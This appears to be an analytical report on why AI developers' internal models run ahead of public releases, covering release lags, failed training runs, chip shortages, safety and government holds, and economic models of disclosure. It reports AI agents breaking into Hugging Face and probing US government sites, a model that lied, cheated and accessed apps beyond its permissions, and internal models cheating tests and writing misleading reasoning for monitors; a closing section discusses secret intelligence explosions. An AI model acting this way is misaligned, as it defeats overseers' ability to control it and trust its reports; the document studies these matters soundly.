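| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 days |
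| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 21 days |

The median time between outside testers getting a model and its release is 15 days. These times are minimums for how long developers held the models, and some may be far too low, since staff usually have a model before outsiders do. The testers may also have had an unfinished version. The sample covers only models whose developers or testers published dates.

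Some testing was very short. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to formally assess it because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, and only GPT-4o and GPT-5 in this table clearly had that much time before launch. If developers began to follow the code closely, a month's lag would become routine, and outsiders would be wrong to take it as a sign that a developer was withholding a model.

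### What inside access is worth

Buck and Anders estimate that inside access is worth about 2.5 months of foresight. They consider early knowledge of model capabilities less important than knowing how a company trains its models to behave and whether its leaders would react sensibly to bad news.

They keep the number small mostly because any single employee knows little. Companies keep some projects secret from their own staff, and employees have to wait like everyone else for news of competitors. They guess that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive.

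They expect the advantage to shrink at first. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 for seven months because it was far ahead, and they doubt it could hold a leading model that long now. The advantage could grow again later if one company pulls clearly ahead. Companies are also moving from selling access to a model toward selling finished products such as coding agents. Outsiders would then learn less even from a prompt release, because a product's users can't easily see what the underlying model is doing. Laws could counteract this, and they mention California's SB 53, which requires developers to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

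The case record fits the first half of this forecast fairly well. As far as the public dates show, no developer has since kept a comparable leap almost entirely secret for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The public learned of GPT-4's abilities and got access to the model at nearly the same time, but developers have since begun to discuss strong models before releasing them. With Mythos Preview, outsiders could read test results after 42 days and use a comparable model after 105. OpenAI disclosed its mathematics model 11 days after starting to train it. The record would not include a model that a company has kept completely secret.

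### Did longer lags go with larger capability gaps?

If a developer's internal progress were perfectly steady, a longer lag would always mean a larger capability gap. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview fit this pattern, since their developers held them for more than three months and both were far ahead of the public models. If the ten-month figure is right, o1 fits too, since it was much better than its predecessors in some areas.

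Other cases don't fit, because progress comes in jumps and the size of the latest jump can matter more than how long a developer has held the model. OpenAI's mathematics model had been in training for four days when the agents using it began the work that solved Navier–Stokes. GPT-4o existed for at least ten weeks before its launch, yet OpenAI described it as only matching the previous model, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code.

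When a long delay before release coincides with a large gap between a developer's unreleased and released models, the gap may have caused the delay. Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally because its abilities had increased so much, beyond the company's earlier trend. A delay for another reason, such as a chip shortage, would not be evidence of a large gap.

The sample also favours impressive models. People looked for the month GPT-4 finished training because GPT-4 turned out to be important. If a developer kept a mediocre model for eight months and then quietly released it, probably nobody has reconstructed the dates.

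## Which other causes slow releases down?

Four kinds of cause can lead to a long gap between releases: stalled or failed training, a shortage of computing power, the developer's own decisions about safety and security, and government action. After a failed training run, the developer may have nothing better than its public model. During a safety review or a government hold, it does have a better model, which its staff can often keep using. In a chip shortage, the developer may lack the chips to train a stronger model, or may have trained one but lack the chips to run it for millions of customers.

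### Stalled and failed training

The best-known reports of stagnation appeared within a week in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had run into trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a leading advocate of training ever larger models on ever more data, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that "everyone is looking for the next thing". About a month later, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that the industry had changed its mind on very little new information and that it was premature to declare the end of scaling. They also took the reversal as a reason to distrust forecasts from industry leaders, who in their view know little more than outsiders and have commercial interests in what they predict.

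OpenAI's troubled model was code-named Orion. In October 2024, The Verge reported that the company planned to launch it by December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the story fake news, and a spokesperson said there were no plans to release a model with that code name that year. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for its next flagship, that both fell short of its researchers' hopes, and that a six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone. Altman confirmed Orion's existence in February 2025, and OpenAI released it on February 27 as GPT-4.5.

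GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it was meant to improve on, but much worse at technical work than o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI already sold. On a hard American school mathematics exam from 2024, GPT-4.5 scored 37%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini.

The November reports were therefore right about Orion but a poor guide to OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 two months before the reports, and it announced a much stronger successor, o3, the month after. Reasoning models then produced the faster progress that Epoch AI measured. Google also recovered quickly and had released Gemini 2.5 Pro by the following March. A failed model shows that one approach has disappointed, but a large developer usually has several under way, and outsiders tend to hear most about the biggest and most expensive.

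Meta's trouble lasted longer. On April 5, 2025, it released two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had pushed the launch back from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify releasing it. In July, The New York Times reported that the main training was finished, Behemoth had done poorly in internal tests, and the leaders of Meta's new superintelligence lab were discussing whether to abandon it. Meta never released Behemoth, and the gap between releases lasted a year, until Muse Spark.

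The year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark is the clearest case of a long gap that meant stagnation. But Meta can't have been stuck for the whole year, because at some point it had an early version of Muse Spark that was better than Llama 4. The release dates don't show when the stall ended and ordinary development of an unreleased model began.

### The disputed case of Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic sold its Claude 3 models in three sizes, with Opus the largest. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the middle size, in June 2024, it promised a Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. By the time it released an improved Sonnet in October, it had removed the promise from its website. Amodei said in a November interview that Anthropic still planned to have a 3.5 Opus, but gave no date. Anthropic never released that model, and its next Opus was Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 444 days after Claude 3 Opus.

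Some people concluded that the training had failed. But Bloomberg reported in November that, according to its sources, Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than the old Opus, though not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account in December 2024. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out well and that Anthropic had chosen to use it internally to generate training data and judge other models' outputs. On this account, the October version of Sonnet was so good because a stronger private model had helped train it, and customers got much of the benefit of Opus at Sonnet's price. This would be a form of distillation, and the writer Gwern Branwen later cited it as an example of what developers might do with their best models.

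Amodei seemed to deny this in January 2025, in the same essay that gave the ambiguous date for Sonnet's training. He wrote that, contrary to some rumours, no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. If he meant both the June and October versions, the SemiAnalysis account is wrong on its main point. If he meant only the June version, he left open whether Opus helped to train the October one, the version the rumours were about.

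Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis agree that the model existed and beat its predecessor, but they disagree about whether it was good enough, which depends partly on price. Anthropic charged five times as much for Claude 3 Opus as for Sonnet, so a new Opus only slightly better than the latest Sonnet would have been hard to sell, even if training had gone well. A disappointing model can still be useful inside the company. Meta said it had used Behemoth, by all accounts a disappointment, to train the smaller Llama 4 models by distillation. Evidence that Anthropic had used the new Opus in the same way would therefore not show that it was hiding a great model.

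Anthropic went well over a year without releasing a new Opus model, but its best public model kept improving, with new Sonnets in June 2024, October 2024 and February 2025. Someone watching only the Opus line might have suspected that Anthropic's progress had collapsed or that it was keeping a stronger model secret.

### Too few chips

DeepSeek's R2 is the delayed release that people most often blame on chips. After DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model became famous in January 2025, Reuters reported that the Chinese company planned to release a successor by early May, but none had appeared by the end of that month. In June, The Information reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with the new model's performance. In August, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek had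 failed to complete a successful training run on them, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. The company then went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model, the newspaper reported.

The chip story is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It came from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not publicly confirm it. The Financial Times article that is the main source for it also gave slow data labelling and Liang's dissatisfaction as causes. DeepSeek also kept releasing models, including an improved R1 in late May and V3.1 in August, a week after the article. V3.1 could answer with or without extended reasoning, which removed much of the need for a separate R2, and DeepSeek may have dropped the R2 name.

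There is better evidence that DeepSeek was short of computing power in general. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power, and promised to use more next time. A company has little reason to invent a weakness like that. The shortage may help explain why V4 took until April 2026, though the report doesn't mention any delay.

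American developers have more chips but far more users. In August 2025, a week after launching GPT-5, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity to run them. If that was true, OpenAI was holding models back for reasons other than secrecy or safety. But Altman didn't name the models, and the claim was convenient just after a launch that had disappointed many people.

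GPT-4.5 had faced the same problem. Altman said OpenAI had run out of graphics chips, so the company first offered the model only to its $200-a-month subscribers while it waited for tens of thousands more. Developers paid 30 times as much to send text to GPT-4.5 as to GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew their access less than five months after launch. GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, was disappointing and unusually expensive to run, and either would have been a reason to hesitate to release it.

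A successful launch can use up the computing power that the next one needs. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September 2026. If OpenAI had released nothing for the next few months, a shortage of computing power would have been a reasonable explanation.

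### Safety and security decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, but that decision only limited who could use a finished model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed model development itself. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by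 one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the most detailed public account of how safety work delays a developer:

- Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.
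- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It extended automated monitoring to much more of its research. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches.

The last of these means that safety can also cause a chip shortage. If a developer has a fixed number of chips and must monitor everything it runs on them, a 20% monitoring overhead cuts useful work by about a sixth.

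Pausing training slows a developer's internal progress, but delaying only the release lets the gap between its internal and public capabilities widen. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore recommends delaying a release only if the developer also slows development and internal use. A late release can look the same from outside in either case.

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to pause again. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as a planned October release and a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra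 at working without human help.

OpenAI's statement, made after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, gave little detail. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes the company's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Associated Press called this a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist in London, supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

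GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to place in one group because an AI agent that ignores its instructions and misreports what it has done is both dangerous and a bad product. One could accurately call the decision a safety hold on a strong model or say that OpenAI had trained a model that didn't work properly, though a company will naturally prefer the first description.

OpenAI paused training and dropped a model between releasing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but this barely shows in the release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, between 59 and 79 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the gap was at most about three weeks longer than OpenAI's usual 56 days.

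### Are the warnings marketing?

Two months later, the debate had shifted to whether companies should release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

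According to these sources, the methods that improve the models also make them harder to check. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at passing them by cheating. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch this, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. If that is right, releases could slow down because capability is rising quickly.

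The companies confirmed much less than this on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Pre-training comes so early that a delay there might not affect release dates until many months later, when few outsiders would connect the two.

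Some people think warnings that a model is too powerful to release are marketing. Liu (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* ("Models too strong to dare release?"), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports the view that AI companies keep repeating such warnings to boast. The suspicion is reasonable, because the claim is easy to make, outsiders can't test it, and it may impress investors. Anthropic had gone public that same month. Denis Newman-Griffis, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, had complained in September that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less they seem to change.

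The companies' actions are the strongest evidence against the marketing explanation. OpenAI gave up a planned launch and paused its largest training run, both of which cost money. The unreleased models certainly exist, because they produced hundreds of mathematical results and carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Mills adds that the Claude version behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased research model, which earlier reports had left unclear. Many of the sources also criticised their own executives, whom they suspected of putting profit first, and an advertising campaign would be unlikely to include such criticism.

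None of this confirms the stronger claim that many of the models may never be safe to release. Worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, and Mills doesn't say how many of the sources had used the models themselves. Both companies had also released new top models earlier that month, so the fears had not yet stopped releases.

### Government holds

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.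 Unlike an ordinary release delay, the order probably disrupted internal use as well, because it applied to staff.

No one outside the government got a clear explanation for the export controls. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that it believed officials had learned of a way to get around the model's safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that the government had not published the order. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that in late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. The government lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration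 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, roughly the risk that the wrong users would get them. It's unclear whether the models had changed or the government had only changed its opinion of them.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary licensing system imposed after the fact. Others suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic, which it had been feuding with over the military use of Claude. Outsiders can't rule that out without seeing the order.

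Two weeks later, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access one customer at a time, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on June 26, after the press had learned of it. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that OpenAI accepted the limited release but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, so the hold lasted about two weeks. Counting the limited release as the launch would make the next gap, to GPT-6 Astra, 69 days instead of 56.

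Sources disagreed that summer about whether the government controlled releases at all. Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official told the same reporters that it did not approve releases (reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finished a framework for reviewing new models in early August but did not publish it. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Since then, a government review has been a possible cause of any late American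 release, and outsiders often can't check whether it was.

### When several causes overlap

In the summer of 2026, at least three of these causes affected OpenAI at once. It slowed Astra for safety reasons, and the new monitoring used computing power that could have gone to research. The government was also involved, though it is hard to tell how much. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, in the same week that officials were briefing companies on the new framework. OpenAI may have acted entirely on its own, or it may have expected the government to ask for a delay. After the launch, demand for Astra filled OpenAI's servers. Siddiqui reports that Altman was then discussing a voluntary safety pause with staff and hoped to get rival developers to join.

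Looking for a single cause of a delay may be a mistake, because several causes can overlap. If a safety review takes six weeks and the chips needed to serve the model arrive in eight, the model comes out after eight weeks. Shortening the review would not bring the release forward. Yet the company could truthfully tell the public that it had spent six weeks on safety, which is the more flattering explanation, and might never mention the chip shortage that set the date.

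Official explanations also tend to come after they would have been most useful. OpenAI acknowledged Orion only when it was about to release the model, and it described its two-week pause in reinforcement learning only once the pause was over. Anthropic has never fully explained what became of Claude 3.5 Opus. Even a prompt and detailed statement can leave out what outsiders most want to know. On August 18, OpenAI said publicly that it had slowed down and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold, but ten days later it began training the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

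## Is a developer's silence good or bad news about its capability?

A developer's silence is, on average, bad news about its capability. A developer with something impressive usually gains by showing it, so outsiders have reason to think less of one that shows nothing. But the strongest developers may also have the most to lose by revealing what they have. If they stay silent too, a developer's silence can lower its expected capability and still raise the chance that it is far ahead. Economists developed the theory behind both effects decades ago while studying why companies withhold information about their products and finances.

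### Why buyers distrust a silent seller

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman can conceal data but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check the claims. Disclosure is free, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom proved that the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase if the buyer considers his reports and understands his motives.

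Suppose developers' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each developer knows its own, and outsiders value a silent developer at the average of all the silent ones. If every developer is silent, that average is 0.5, so any developer above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Once those developers have disclosed, the average of the rest is 0.25, so any developer above 0.25 gains by disclosing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only silent developer left is the weakest, which has nothing to gain by disclosing.

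Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would justify. A buyer who understands the salesman also isn't fooled on average, so the buyer's opinion can't be too high on average. An opinion that is never too low and not too high on average must be right every time. Sanford Grossman used essentially the same argument in a paper on warranties published the same year.

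The buyer in this theory is extremely sceptical. If the salesman reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes that the product barely meets it. An equally sceptical outsider would assume that an AI developer has nothing better than its best public model, even if it has stopped releasing models.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the least favourable one reported. It is sensible to read the benchmark scores a developer chooses for a launch announcement in the same way.

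The assumption that outsiders can check an AI developer's disclosures holds fairly well for public releases, because anyone can test the model. It fails for unsupported statements, such as Altman's remark that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5, because a developer without such models could have said the same thing. The assumption that outsiders can tell when a developer is holding something back usually fails too.

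### When disclosure is costly, or there may be nothing to disclose

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure, such as the fee for an auditor who makes the information credible. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) works through a version with evenly spread values. If disclosure costs 0.1, a developer with capability *x* is left with *x* − 0.1 after disclosing. If every developer below a threshold *d* stays silent, the silent ones average *d*/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so *d* − 0.1 = *d*/2, which gives *d* = 0.2. Developers below 0.2 stay silent, and outsiders value them at 0.1, their true average. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer means a developer has the lowest capability.

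In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. An annual earnings forecast, for example, can move the share price without changing earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can seem to have no news.

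Suppose that disclosure is free, but that a developer has nothing to disclose with probability *q*, and that such developers are of average capability. Outsiders then estimate a silent developer's capability at √*q* / (1 + √*q*). If *q* is 25%, the estimate is 1/3. Half of the silent developers have nothing yet, and the other half are hiding a result below 1/3. If *q* falls to 4% as time passes, the estimate drops to about 0.17. A long gap is therefore worse news than a short one, because the developer has had more time to produce something.

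Outsiders seldom know when an AI developer has finished a training run, so they often can't tell whether a silent developer has a model to release. But the longer the silence lasts, the harder it is to assume that the developer's capability is average. Having nothing to release after a year may itself be a sign of trouble, as it was for Meta after Llama 4.

### When the strongest developers stay silent too

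In the models so far, no developer stays silent because its results are too good. Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model makes that possible by adding a competitor, which harms the firm if it comes to believe the firm is worth more than a certain amount. Suijs combined this threat with Verrecchia's fixed cost.

If the basic disclosure cost stays at 0.1 and rivals do 0.55 of damage to any developer they believe to be above 0.9, disclosure costs the top tenth of developers 0.65. A developer at 0.95 would be left with 0.30 after disclosing. If the whole top tenth stays silent, the silent group consists of everyone below *d* and everyone above 0.9, and its average is (*d*²/2 + 0.095) / (*d* + 0.1). Setting that average equal to *d* − 0.1, which is what a developer at *d* would get by disclosing, gives *d*² = 0.21, so *d* is about 0.46.

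| | Everyone pays 0.1 | The top tenth pays 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold below which developers stay silent | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Average capability of silent developers | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Share of all developers that are silent | 20% | 56% |
| Share of silent developers from the top tenth | 0% | 18% |

Even the best developer would have only 0.35 after disclosing, slightly less than the 0.36 it gets by staying silent. Developers between 0.20 and 0.46 now stay silent too, because outsiders can no longer be sure that a silent developer is weak.

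In this example, when an outsider learns that a developer is silent, the developer's expected capability falls from 0.5 to 0.36, but the chance that it is in the top tenth rises from 10% to 18%. An investor who cares about the average should therefore think less of the developer, while someone worried about a dangerous hidden model should worry more.

The same costs can also lead to a different outcome. If outsiders assume that only weak developers stay silent, they value silence at 0.1. The top developers then prefer to disclose, because they keep at least 0.25 after the disclosure cost of 0.65, and their disclosures make the outsiders' assumption correct. The tipping point is a silence value of about 0.33, above which the strongest developers tend to join the silent group and below which they tend to leave it. If disclosure cost the top developers more than 0.8, only the outcome in which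 they stay silent would remain. At intermediate costs, the meaning of a developer's silence depends partly on what outsiders already believe about silence, so it is hard to interpret even for someone who knows all the costs.

Suijs found that it can also be only the middling firms that stay silent. If rivals inflict damage of 0.7 on any developer they believe to be above 0.5, developers between 0.5 and 0.7 stay silent, while weaker ones pay 0.1 to prove that they are no threat. An AI developer that wants to avoid a government review could have a similar reason to publish tests showing that its model isn't dangerous.

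Strong firms may also stay silent without fearing anyone. In *Too Cool for School*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) consider outsiders who have other, imperfect information about quality. Medium-quality firms may send costly signals to distinguish themselves from weak ones, while the best firms don't bother. The best can rely on the other information to set them apart from the weak, and their restraint shows confidence. *False Modesty* describes a similar pattern for good news that outsiders can verify. A quiet half-year would perhaps hurt a developer with a long record of leading models less than it would hurt a newcomer, but it's hard to say whether any AI company stays quiet out of confidence.

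### What an AI developer loses by disclosing

The most direct disadvantage of releasing a strong model is that rivals can distill it. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* describes a trade-off that applies well here. When a firm reveals an improvement, its competitor is discouraged to learn that the firm is efficient, but can also copy part of the improvement and become more efficient itself. Disclosure is less attractive when more of the knowledge leaks.

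A developer can avoid much of this disadvantage by publishing what a model has done without giving anyone access to it. OpenAI did this when it announced its Navier–Stokes solution. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a rival would learn far less from it than from millions of the model's answers. A developer that releases no models may therefore still disclose some of what they can do.

A separate problem is that an announcement alerts competitors as long as they believe it. In AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. He expects the leaders of a company with AGI to fear that publicity would make competitors race harder. He used to share that fear, but now thinks rivals will be racing about as hard as they can anyway.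 If he is right, one more announcement would do little harm.

Company leaders may also fear their own government. Kokotajlo compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut their funding. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic gave AI developers an example from their own industry. It covered even the restricted Mythos 5, so a limited release would not have protected the company. A developer trying to avoid such an order through secrecy would have to hide the model from the government entirely.

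Safety concerns can justify withholding a model, but they give a developer little reason to keep quiet about it. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview while withholding the model, and OpenAI announced its partial pause on Astra, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If a developer says nothing about a strong model, the reasons are more likely commercial or political. Safety would be a reason for silence if describing the model would itself help people misuse it.

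### What secrecy costs

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI companies weren't already building in secret. Most of them hope to raise billions of dollars from investors who care about revenue and user growth, and a secret product can't have 100 million users. A well-known product also attracts staff, who could earn a good salary elsewhere and may want the status of working on something important. According to the post, some founders, such as Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, also seem to enjoy releasing products.

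Competition discourages secrecy when several companies have similar models, because withholding one loses sales and protects little that the others don't already know. If one company is far ahead, its older models may still outsell everyone else's, and competitors have more to gain by copying its best model. It therefore makes sense for the example to assign the higher cost only to the top developers.

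Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. She said companies might not want to reveal how quickly they are finding better ways to build AI, because a very fast pace would draw competitors' attention and lead them to try to copy the company, while a very slow one would be embarrassing. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that when progress is slow, "investors lose heart". A company making ordinary progress would have less to fear from publishing the number.

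Cotra was talking about the speed of internal research rather than model releases, but the same reasoning probably applies to both. When a company suddenly stops discussing its progress, outsiders have reason to take more seriously both the possibility that it is stuck and the possibility that it is far ahead. To judge how likely each is, they would also need some idea of how many developers are in each position, and at any one time more are probably stuck than far ahead.

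### Releasing just enough to stay ahead

A strong developer can also release a model weaker than its best. In the worked example, a developer at 0.95 could release a model that shows a capability of only 0.89. If outsiders believed that was its best, the developer would lose the usual 0.1 for releasing and be left with 0.79, far more than the 0.36 it gets by staying silent. If every top developer did this, the silent ones would all be weak again, and the hidden capability would belong to developers whose releases looked normal.

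*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known account of such a strategy. Its scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Cotra summarises OpenBrain's strategy as releasing products "slightly better" than its competitors' best while keeping its strongest models for internal use.

The scenario itself is less tidy. OpenBrain releases models when rivals start to catch up:

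- In early 2026, several competing models match or beat its public model, Agent-0, so it releases Agent-1, which it has already been using for research.
- In late 2026, as others seem to be closing in again, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.
- In July 2027, rivals release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. It responds with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of a model it has had since March.

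OpenBrain never releases Agent-2 during this period, and it keeps the full Agent-3 to itself. But the model it does release, Agent-3-mini, is far better than competitors' models. OpenBrain's releases are more than six months apart, so it would look slow compared with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. An outsider who expected a company with a large secret lead to keep releasing models at a normal pace would not recognise OpenBrain as such a company.

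A company that wanted to keep a normal release schedule would need each release to be far enough ahead of rivals to stay ahead until the next one. Suppose rivals' public models improve by one point a month, the leader releases a model every two months, and its best internal model is six points ahead of the best rival product. The leader then has to release a model slightly more than two points ahead, so it can hold back almost four points. In general, it can hold back at most *G* − *wR* on release day, where *G* is its internal lead over the best rival product, *w* is the rivals' monthly progress and *R* is the number of months between releases.

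With a lead of two points or less, this leader couldn't hold anything back without falling behind before its next release. In practice it would need a larger margin, because rivals improve in jumps and may have hidden models of their own. But a lead can grow quickly once AI speeds up the leader's research. If the leader starts six points ahead and improves by three points a month while its rivals improve by one, it is 18 points ahead after six months. It could then hold back almost 16 points without changing its release schedule or its visible lead.

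Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led the industry for much more than three months. A company could still be holding back a much stronger model, because releasing only slightly better models would keep its public lead small. Falling behind is better evidence against this strategy, since a company with a much stronger model in reserve could release something to regain first place. Even then, something else may be delaying the stronger model, as safety testing delayed OpenAI's Astra.

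### Could an intelligence explosion stay secret?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly improve far beyond human ability. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". When it was published in 2025, its author believed that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's mathematics model have since made that harder to believe.

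A company would have reason to hide its best models if they were worth more to it as research tools than as products, and if it feared that public alarm would lead the government to shut it down, slow it down or nationalise it. If the research took only a few months, the company wouldn't need to keep the secret for long.

Large projects are hard to keep secret because they usually need many people, any of whom might talk. The post argues that AI workers would make such a project easier to hide, because a company can monitor everything they do, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. A small group of scientists could direct thousands of them. The company could move its other researchers to unrelated projects to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. Kokotajlo expects only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest systems could be trusted. He also expects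 company leaders to tell the White House, so that the president would see any whistleblower as a traitor.

The post lists several practical objections, which its author considers reasonable but not decisive:

- **Training data:** A company might need to learn from its interactions with customers, which would be hard to do with a secret model. Kokotajlo accepts that this could make secrecy impossible but doesn't expect it to matter in the next few years.
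- **Data centres:** Anyone with satellite images can see large data centres. But the company would have built most of them beforehand, and from outside they look the same whether they serve customers or run research agents.
- **Money:** The post's very rough central guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, but it had a hugely popular product. A secretive company could still sell weaker models or give a few firms in industries such as finance limited access to better ones.
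- **Spies:** Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, which weakens the case for secrecy on national security grounds. It wouldn't necessarily help the public. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project while Congress was largely in the dark.

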